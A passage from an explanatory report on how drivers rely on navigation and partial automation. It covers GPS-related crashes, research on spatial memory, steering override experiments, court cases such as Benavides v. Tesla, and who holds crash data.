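| Crash involving only one vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour or wrong destination | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science classified the stories and agreed well on a test set of 40. They identified a technical cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of those, the map showed the road, but one of the road's attributes was missing or wrong. Physical features such as width and surface accounted for 30, and bridge height for 17. Missing attributes affected lorry drivers most, since a route that suits a car may pass under a bridge too low for a lorry. Roads or places missing from the map contributed to only five incidents,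 and temporary closures to three.

Drivers also made mistakes when instructions were too simple for a complicated junction. One man, driving at night, heard an instruction to turn right where a railway ran directly beside a motorway slip road. He turned onto the tracks and drove along them for ten kilometres, until a train came and he jumped out. Map matching probably made this kind of mistake worse. If the software shifts the car's position from the railway to the road beside it, the screen shows the car on the correct road.

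Drivers in many of these incidents had ample time to reconsider. The coders did not measure how much, but getting stranded, driving to the wrong country or covering 48 kilometres on the wrong side of a motorway usually takes longer than a couple of seconds. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada and ended up on a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

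Bad directions played little part in other incidents. The driver was distracted in 21 of the deadly ones, and in five of these was using a feature that the trip did not require. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the directions to a charging station, so his case is more like these than like those of people who obeyed a wrong instruction. A more accurate map would not have helped him or the cyclist.

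These stories cannot show how common such accidents are. Journalists prefer to report deaths and absurdities, so the share of fatal incidents is probably too high. But when a driver dies alone, nobody may ever learn that navigation played a part. The number of harmless trips is also unknown but must be enormous, so following directions may well cause serious harm on only a tiny fraction of trips. The stories do show that having time to check does not always prevent overreliance.

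The drivers may have trusted the navigation because they didn't know the area. Where the stories showed whether the driver was local, 78% of the incidents involved people from outside the area. That figure may partly reflect that people use navigation more in places they don't know, and it leaves out the 37% of drivers whom Lin and colleagues could not classify. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". Her explanation makes sense, because although she had time to question the instruction, she had nothing to compare it with.

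### The bridge in Hickory

The best-known recent case involves a map that was years out of date. On 30 September 2022, before driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, Philip Paxson entered the trip into Google Maps, according to WCNC, a local television station. The route crossed Snow Creek on a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. His Jeep went over the unguarded edge and fell about 20 feet, and he drowned.

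He had several minutes between seeing the route and reaching the creek, but little could have warned him in that time. The family had recently moved from Florida and did not know the area well, according to the legal information site Enjuris, and his wife had taken a different road home. It was dark, and there was no barrier. At 35 mph, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs about 128 feet to stop, so he would have had to recognise the missing road from that distance by headlight. Automatic emergency braking probably would not have helped either, because it responds to vehicles and people in the road, not to gaps.

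In September 2020, two years before the crash, a local resident used the "suggest an edit" function in Google Maps to report that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing it, according to emails in the court filing that Schoenbaum (2023) described for the Associated Press. The family alleges that Google did nothing further. According to Enjuris, the map still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, seven months after Paxson's death.

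The family sued in Wake County on 19 September 2023. The defendants include Google, Tarde, LLC, and others whom the family's lawyers call private road owners (Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners*, 2023). The family accuses the defendants of negligence and wilful conduct and wants punitive damages (McGraw Hill, *Family Sues Google for Father’s Death*, 2023). A Google spokesperson expressed sympathy and told Schoenbaum that the company aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the suit. No ruling or settlement has been widely reported, so the claims about what Google knew and failed to do remain allegations.

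The map was only one of several failures, whatever the court decides. The bridge was on a private road, and no public agency was responsible for it. Nobody put up a lasting barrier in the nine years before the crash, although residents did so afterward. A barrier would have protected every driver, including those not using a phone. But a map company can correct an error for all its users at once, and a report from a nearby resident is about the best evidence it can get. Phone location data might offer another check, since a bridge that no car has crossed for years is probably closed.

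### Whether habitual use weakens spatial memory

Paxson had never learned the roads around Hickory. More worryingly, people who use navigation for years may become worse at learning any roads. Studies of this usually use "GPS" to mean turn-by-turn directions.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions about past habits. Participants then explored two virtual mazes, in which paths led from a central platform toward mountains, trees and other landmarks.

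In one maze, participants saw 12 paths in pairs and learned which path of each pair held an object. They could remember where the path lay among the landmarks, or memorise a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids". Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently and left the objects where they were. A path that had been on the left might now be on the right, so the memorised rule could fail, but remembering the path's location still worked. Participants drew a map of the other maze from memory.

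People with more lifetime GPS use tended to notice fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26), draw poorer maps (−0.22) and do worse the first time they saw the new pairs (−0.22). Each correlation accounts for only about 5% to 7% of the differences between people. GPS use had no clear connection with how quickly they learned either maze.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Dahmani and Bohbot had not originally planned a follow-up, and most of the others had moved away or could not be reached. Of the 13, those who had used GPS more in between declined more in map drawing (correlation −0.52) and on their second attempt at the new pairs (−0.68). These are large correlations, but with so few people the second could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. The correlation for the first attempt was close to zero.

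Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use causes the decline. They reason that if poor navigators used GPS to compensate, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, but heavy users did not. However, the participants were bad judges of their own ability. Their ratings were unrelated to performance in the map-drawing maze, and people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse with the new pairs in the other maze. Someone with a weak spatial memory could therefore get lost more often and use GPS more as a result, without reporting a poor sense of direction. Dahmani and Bohbot also warn against strong conclusions and ask for a larger study.

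The wider literature weakly supports the same conclusion. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability* and combined the results of 18.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the surroundings | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Success in finding the way | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

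The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those studies tested people while they were using GPS. They measured whether directions help people reach a place, not how well people manage without them. Miola and colleagues rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. They also think cause may run in both directions, because poor navigators may use GPS more and then get less practice.

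Experiments could separate the two, but most have covered a single outing. Six compared how well people knew an area after navigating it with GPS or by some other method. GPS users did worse in two, better on at least one measure in two, and about the same in two. In one of the studies where they did better, they could still use the device during the test. In the closest thing to a long-term experiment, people used GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week. After three months, their ability to find their way had not measurably changed. This is only mild evidence against a decline, because three months may be too short and the reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias.

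Newer results are mixed too. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, found in two studies with 249 people that those who felt more dependent on GPS navigated worse. But their participants used it sensibly, most often to estimate journey times and traffic, and less in places they knew. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (2024) reports no link between reliance on GPS and the ability to find one's way.

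In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, a 2025 study, people who kept GPS as a backup in case they forgot a route scored 84 on average on a test of remembering where information came from, while those who did not use GPS scored 91. It seems more likely that forgetful people want a backup than that having one made them forgetful. GPS users also tended to be more mobile drivers, and for someone who would otherwise give up unfamiliar trips, that benefit could easily outweigh a small loss of spatial memory.

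Following turn-by-turn directions for years may therefore weaken spatial memory slightly, but nobody has shown that it does. A convincing study would randomly assign regular drivers to use GPS or do without it for a year or more, then test all of them without it.

### What the driver can no longer check

A driver can become more vulnerable even if their spatial memory does not decline. Someone who has followed GPS directions to work every day for a year may have a good memory and still not know the way. This person seldom gets lost, and is safer than a driver who reads printed directions at the wheel. In one experiment in the Padua review, drivers made fewer errors with GPS than with a printed sheet. The person who relies on GPS is still vulnerable on the rare occasions when the device fails.

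A dead battery or a lost signal is easier to deal with than a wrong instruction, because the driver knows about it and can stop and ask someone. A wrong instruction sounds like a right one, so to notice it the driver needs some independent idea of where the road should go. A driver supervising a car that fails to react to a stopped lorry also needs an independent idea of what should happen, but has less time to discover that it is missing.

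Even an alert driver has good reasons to carry on when a road looks doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 route in 100,000 is dangerous, and that every dangerous route includes a doubtful-looking road. If 1 safe route in 100 also includes one, a driver who meets such a road is on a dangerous route only about once in 1,000 times. Driving on nearly always works, and each success makes the next rough track look less alarming. Stopping for a minute to check each time would take about 17 hours for every dangerous route avoided, which is well worth it to avoid dying in a desert but not to avoid a long detour. Someone who knows the area can do much better than always stopping or always driving on, because they know which tracks flood.

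The software could supply some of this knowledge. Lin and colleagues want it to consider the vehicle and the weather, so that it does not send a family saloon down dirt roads after 20 centimetres of rain. They also suggest that when the measured position keeps differing slightly from the map, the device should prompt the driver to check that the car is on a legal road. Such a prompt would be more useful than the general warning many devices show at the start of every trip, because it would appear when there is something to see. It would need to be rare, though, because a prompt to look around is even easier to ignore than a false collision alarm.

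### One voice for directions and driving

So far, navigation and control have mostly had separate displays and sounds. Newer assistants use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to talk with the driver, so one voice can suggest a route, explain a hazard and help with handing over control. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that this makes the boundaries between those abilities harder to see. A driver who has had months of good traffic advice may trust the same voice about whether it is safe to look away.

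Choosing good routes and braking in an emergency are almost unrelated abilities. Good routes depend on the map and on traffic data, while recognising a stopped car at night depends on the radar, the camera and a threshold. A driver would therefore learn nothing about the brakes from thirty good route suggestions, however much they raised the driver's trust. Drivers also have many more occasions to form an opinion of the navigation than of emergency braking, because they hear directions on every trip. A few silly directions could also lead a driver to switch off an excellent braking system.

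Nobody has yet shown that trust carries over like this. Feng calls it "a mechanism to investigate", and notes that a person may accept route suggestions from a system but refuse to let it handle a difficult manoeuvre. Most drivers already know that a system that gives good directions may not drive well, but it is unclear whether they remember this when the navigation and driving functions use the same friendly voice.

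Conversation creates a further problem in Level 3 cars, where the driver may be doing something else until the car needs help. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the roadworks, or may only be cooperating. A follow-up question could settle it, but at 62 mph the car travels 364 feet during a four-second exchange. A sentence such as "you can continue reading" also implies that the car will cope, whether or not it can.

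If the car makes a dangerous mistake and then explains it fluently, the driver may trust it and rely on it again before anyone has fixed the fault. Feng proposes experiments that vary the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately, while keeping the style of presentation the same. Some drivers would get excellent directions from a car that drives badly, and others would get poor directions from one that drives well. Researchers would record how closely each group watches the road, which is better evidence of reliance than asking people how much they like the assistant.

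## Who can overrule the car and who answers for a crash

A driver who doubts a navigation instruction can overrule it by driving past the turn. To overrule a car that is already braking or steering, the driver has to use a pedal, the steering wheel or a switch, and may have less than a second to do it. Whether the driver can overrule the car also affects who should answer for a crash, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they had no chance to stop.

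### Pedal, wheel and off switch

Adaptive cruise control is the easiest system to overrule. Touching the brake switches it off, and pressing the accelerator takes the car above the set speed until the driver releases it. Lane centring gives way when the driver turns the wheel firmly. In the Fords that the NTSB examined, a driver in hands-free mode could steer within the lane without switching BlueCruise off. Accelerating past 80 mph switched the car to the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

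Emergency braking is a harder case, because a driver who presses the accelerator while the car is braking may be escaping a danger or heading into one. United Nations Regulation 152 requires that drivers be able to interrupt the warning and the braking with a deliberate action, such as flooring the accelerator, that shows they are aware of the emergency. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 also requires carmakers to let drivers override emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. FMVSS 127, the US braking standard, leaves the design of any override to the carmaker.

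The American standard is stricter about off switches than European law, since it will forbid a control whose only purpose is to disable automatic emergency braking (AEB). European law allows one, but the driver must take a sequence of actions to use it, and the system must come back on whenever the car starts. It makes sense to treat switching AEB off differently from overriding it, because a driver who switches it off is judging every situation until the next start, including ones nobody can foresee, rather than a single situation they can see.

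Ford's design was close to the European one. Drivers could switch off AEB but not the forward collision warning, and AEB came back on each time the car started. BlueCruise still worked with AEB off, so a driver could take both hands off the wheel without automatic emergency braking. The NTSB lists this among the deficiencies of Ford's system because it wants safety systems to run together, so that one can compensate for another's known limits.

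The objection is strong for this car. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not respond to vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, so with AEB off, only the driver could brake for one. Ford could answer that the driver is supposed to be the backup, and that AEB did not brake in either fatal crash anyway. The board does not name the switch as a cause of either crash. Still, requiring AEB to be on during hands-free driving would cost Ford very little, and few drivers can have a good reason to want it off.

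### Why steering is harder to share than braking

At higher speeds, a car can steer around an obstacle when it is already too late to stop. Suppose it has to move six feet sideways and the tyres can push it sideways at half a g:

> time needed = √(2 × sideways distance / sideways acceleration)

This comes to about 0.9 seconds at any speed. Automatic braking at 1 g, including the 0.2 seconds the brakes take to reach full force, has to start about 0.8 seconds before impact at 25 mph and 1.6 seconds before at 62 mph. So steering offers no advantage at 25 mph, but at 62 mph it can start later than braking. A real car needs a little longer than 0.9 seconds because its tyres take time to build up sideways force. It must then straighten before it leaves the road or meets oncoming traffic.

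A startled driver who stamps on the brake helps a car that is already braking by itself, but a driver startled by automatic steering tends to hold the wheel still or turn it back, which can cancel the manoeuvre. Designers can prevent this with steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel sends an electrical signal instead of turning the front wheels through a shaft. The car can then ignore the driver's steering during an emergency, as Muslim and Itoh's simulated system did in the blind-spot scenario. If the steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, the driver can correct the car's mistakes but can also disrupt its correct manoeuvres.

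In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off with 48 drivers aged 20 to 30 in a simulator. The car travelled at a constant 60 km/h (37 mph), and nobody could brake. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered from the right and stopped in the lane about one second ahead, and the system steered left around it.

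One group of 16 drivers had a disconnected wheel. They could feel the system steering, but their own steering had no effect while it did. The other two groups kept a connected wheel, with a motor about three times as strong in one group as in the other. Each driver met eight obstacles in nine short drives, and the system acted correctly every time. On the tenth drive, it failed: it did not respond to an obstacle for half of each group, and it steered the other half into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

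| Steering wheel | Collisions when the system worked | Collisions when it steered wrongly | Collisions when it did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Connected, strong motor | 6 of 128 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Connected, weak motor | 29 of 128 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance. But some drivers with a disconnected wheel reported waiting for the system and reacting late or not at all, although they could steer normally once it failed to act. Bhardwaj and colleagues had told all the drivers that the system would always help, which probably made this more likely.

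The other two columns roughly show when strong steering is worthwhile. In 100 real emergencies, the strong motor would prevent about 18 collisions that the weak one would not. In 100 false activations, it would cause about 50 more collisions than the weak one. If all these collisions are equally bad, the strong motor is better only when there are fewer than about 36 false activations for every 100 real emergencies. Comparing the disconnected wheel with the weak motor gives the same figure.

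This is a much stricter limit than the one for braking. In the earlier illustration, a car that braked falsely ten times for each real emergency could still do more good than harm, because most needless stops hurt nobody, whereas a needless swerve into oncoming traffic usually hurts somebody. The experiment had only eight drivers per cell, and it makes false steering look worse than it would be on an empty road, since there was always a vehicle to hit. Still, it seems right to require more certainty before a car steers than before it brakes.

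Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a motor that applies more force when the system's confidence is high and less when it is low. This would help with doubtful detections, but not when the system is wrong with high confidence, which is when the driver most needs to overpower the motor.

Lane keeping involves a milder version of the same choice. *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (Park, Han and Lee, 2018) cites earlier research in which drivers struggled to override steering assistance stronger than 3 newton-metres. The researchers tested strengths of 1, 2 and 3 newton-metres on 18 people in a simulator. The strongest setting kept the car closest to its line, but drivers rated its disturbance at 51 out of 100, compared with 18 for the weakest. Drivers were most satisfied at about 2.3 newton-metres. If a carmaker strengthens the assistance for safety, drivers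 may therefore switch it off.

Under United Nations Regulation 79, drivers must be able to override lane centring with no more than 50 newtons of force at the rim of the steering wheel, about the weight of five litres of water. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is 9.5 newton-metres of torque. Drivers in the earlier research struggled at a third of that level, so a car can meet the rule and still feel overpowering to its driver.

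### When the car is wrong, and when the driver is

Drivers with the strong motor told Bhardwaj and colleagues that they recognised the false steering but could not overpower it in time, so their authority to override the car was useless. False braking can also happen too fast to override, because a car braking at full force from 62 mph loses nearly half its speed before a typical driver can respond. An override does little against a short, violent error, though it is useful against a long, gentle one, such as the phantom braking that Tesla owners reported.

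A driver can also overrule a car that was doing nothing wrong. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through the turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in the front room. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and told investigators that the car had been driving itself. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

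ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) cites court documents saying that the accelerator pedal went all the way down within six seconds, the car reached 73 mph, and the driver neither braked nor tried to turn away. Investigators found no mechanical fault. A car at 73 mph carries about six times the energy of one at 30 mph, so without the override the crash would probably have damaged a wall but killed no one.

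The reason he pressed the pedal is less clear. He says he passed out. Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and tests found no alcohol or street drugs. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which suggests he found the car's driving too slow, but an impatient driver would normally brake or steer on seeing a house ahead. Tesla's head of artificial intelligence wrote that the accelerator stayed down even after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). That fits an unconscious driver, or one who mistook the accelerator for the brake, at least as well as an impatient one. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

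The crash exposes a weak assumption behind override rules. Regulation 152 treats a hard press on the accelerator as evidence that the driver knows what is happening. If the Katy driver was unconscious or confused, the pedal sent the same signal as it would have under an alert driver's foot, and the car had no simple way to distinguish the two.

A car could override a driver who accelerates dangerously. An ordinary car's brakes can overcome its motor, and a map and a camera can show that a street is residential and about to end. From September 2028, Japan will require new automatic cars to limit acceleration when the driver floors the accelerator from a standstill with an obstacle just ahead, as often happens when people confuse the pedals. That rule would not cover a car already moving at speed, as in Katy. Extending it to moving cars would sometimes stop a driver with good reason to accelerate,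 like Ottley, whose car would not let him pull away from the vehicle behind. But few emergencies require driving at 70 mph on a 30 mph street, so limiting how far drivers can exceed the speed limit there would take very little useful control away from them.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even when that person had little control over it. She compares the operator, who protects the system and its maker by absorbing moral and legal blame, to the crumple zone that protects a car's occupants by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which crews had to interpret confusing equipment quickly and then took much of the blame.

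The Uber crash in Tempe is an example from driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, but the operator behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish objects that attention goes to the operator's lapse rather than to the decisions that made it likely and dangerous. She does not claim that operators are always innocent, and this one was not watching the road.

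The usual reply is that drivers accept the duty to supervise. Carmakers state it in the manual and on the screen, and the law already makes drivers responsible for what their cars do. A business coalition supporting Tesla argues in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that it was "well known" by 2019 that drivers using such systems had to stay ready to intervene. This is a reasonable answer to a driver who ignores the warnings and then sues the carmaker. It is less convincing if, as critics argue, people cannot supervise the way they agreed to. It does not answer pedestrians or people in other cars, because they never agreed to anything.

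### The Florida verdict

A jury weighed these arguments in Benavides v. Tesla. On 25 April 2019, a driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, in a Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

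The driver had partly overruled the car. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account of the case on a car complaints site, he said that Autopilot limited his speed to 45 mph on that road and that he was exceeding this limit by pressing the accelerator. Autopilot stayed engaged. But according to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla contends that accelerating past the set speed also disables forward emergency braking. If so, a driver who only wants to go faster may not realise that he has also disabled emergency braking, and the plaintiffs argued that this driver barely understood what Autopilot could do.

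Tesla blamed the driver entirely. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), it compared the crash to other accidents "since cell phones were invented". The driver had admitted that he was not driving safely, but in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that "he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision", according to Stempel (2025). She threw out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury consider Tesla's design and warnings, partly because owners might find it hard to locate the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

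The plaintiffs argued that the car did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, had no camera to check that the driver was watching, and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The driver was not a defendant because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

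Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The appeal court could throw out the whole verdict, order a new trial, or reduce the punitive damages. These are the amounts that Tesla would owe if its share of the compensation stays the same:

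| Punitive damages | Who proposes it | Total Tesla would owe |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | The jury | $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation, $128 million | Attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, as a fallback | $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share, $43 million | Washington Legal Foundation, as a fallback | $85 million |
| None | Washington Legal Foundation | $43 million |

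Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports the states' position. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, argues that Florida law reserves such damages for conduct close to manslaughter. It points out that Tesla followed industry standards, kept improving its warnings, and was not the party most at fault. Before the trial, however, Bloom thought jurors could reasonably conclude from the evidence that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life" in order to develop its product and maximise profit, Michigan Public reports.

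In its brief, the Chamber of Commerce also disputes the finding that the car was defective. Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and the Chamber argues that the missing features were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. This argument is weaker than it sounds for two of the three missing features, because General Motors had sold a Cadillac since 2017 that allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera. The argument is better for the third, braking for objects outside the car's lane, because a car that does this will probably brake unnecessarily more often, a problem that FMVSS 127 tests for with parked cars.

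Benavides only partly fits Elish's account. The driver took most of the blame, but for speeding and looking for his phone, which he could control. The jury also faulted the car's design, and Tesla faces by far the larger known bill. An earlier jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first such case with a victim outside the car. Two trials are not enough to establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference if jurors recognize that drivers agreed to supervise the car and bystanders did not.

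### The Philadelphia prosecution

Criminal prosecutors, by contrast, have to prove a case against a particular defendant and cannot divide fault into percentages. The Philadelphia driver faces charges that include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, and her case is still pending. Elish's argument is a weak defense for her, because if the NTSB is right about her drinking, speeding and probable phone use, she could have avoided all three regardless of how Ford designed the car.

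But the board also found that Ford contributed to the crash by letting its hands-free system run that fast in a work zone. Ford faces much milder consequences than the driver. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford's chief executive asking for changes to new vehicles and a reply within 90 days, but the board can only make recommendations. If prosecutors convict the driver and Ford changes nothing, its system could contribute to another crash in the same way.

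The San Antonio driver's case would be a better test of Elish's idea. He was responsible for watching the road, but a court that considered only where he was looking would overlook the fact that his brief glances kept resetting the monitoring timer.

Drivers can also try to shift blame to the car. In the Katy case, the driver blamed the automation, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla within days. A driver who says the car was in control may sincerely believe it or may be using it as an excuse, and it would be hard to tell which without data from the car.

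Regulators can act without deciding who was to blame for a particular crash. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can demand a recall to protect people from future crashes, though a recall would not compensate past victims. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the agency has upgraded an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas, which began after crashes in which Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility.

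### Who holds the evidence

Assigning blame for a crash depends on knowing what the car and the driver each did in the last few seconds before it. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed, braking and accelerator position around a crash. US rules list the data a recorder must store, but the list does not include whether partial automation was on, what alerts it gave or whether it had a fault. Each carmaker decides whether to record these.

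Data was missing in both Ford crashes. None of the Mach-E's recorders stored whether its speed-limiting cruise control was on or what speed limit the car had detected. The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash partly on how Ford had combined that system with BlueCruise, but the car's data did not show whether the driver was using the cruise control. In San Antonio, one stream of data the car sent to Ford ended about five and a half minutes before the crash.

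In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand a crash, and asked NHTSA to have cars capture that data and carmakers report it in a standard format. In 2026 the NTSB closed all three requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them. It now wants every new car capable of partial automation to record whether the system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave, and any faults in the system or the emergency brakes.

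The carmaker often controls the best evidence about a crash for which it may be liable. Four days after the Katy crash, Tesla announced that its data showed the driver pressing the accelerator, according to Covering Katy News. The NTSB later confirmed this. In other litigation, Electrek reports, Tesla was sanctioned in October 2025 over crash data that it had said did not exist. A company that can quickly publish crash data when the data clear it should be able to produce them in other cases too.

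Regulators have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. But a carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford's cars did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and Ford learned of a fatal crash from an online forum. Tesla's cars do transmit crash data, which helps explain why Tesla has filed about 85% of the reports.

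These counts are therefore a bad way to compare carmakers. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable crashes a year, but one learns of 90 through its cars' own signals and the other learns of only 10, from lawyers, police and news stories. The first would look nine times as dangerous. The order also gives carmakers a reason not to find out about crashes. The NTSB wants NHTSA to remove that reason by requiring all new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of a reportable crash.

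The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can try to disprove this. The rule gives carmakers a reason to hand over the data they have, but a court cannot order them to disclose data that the car never recorded.
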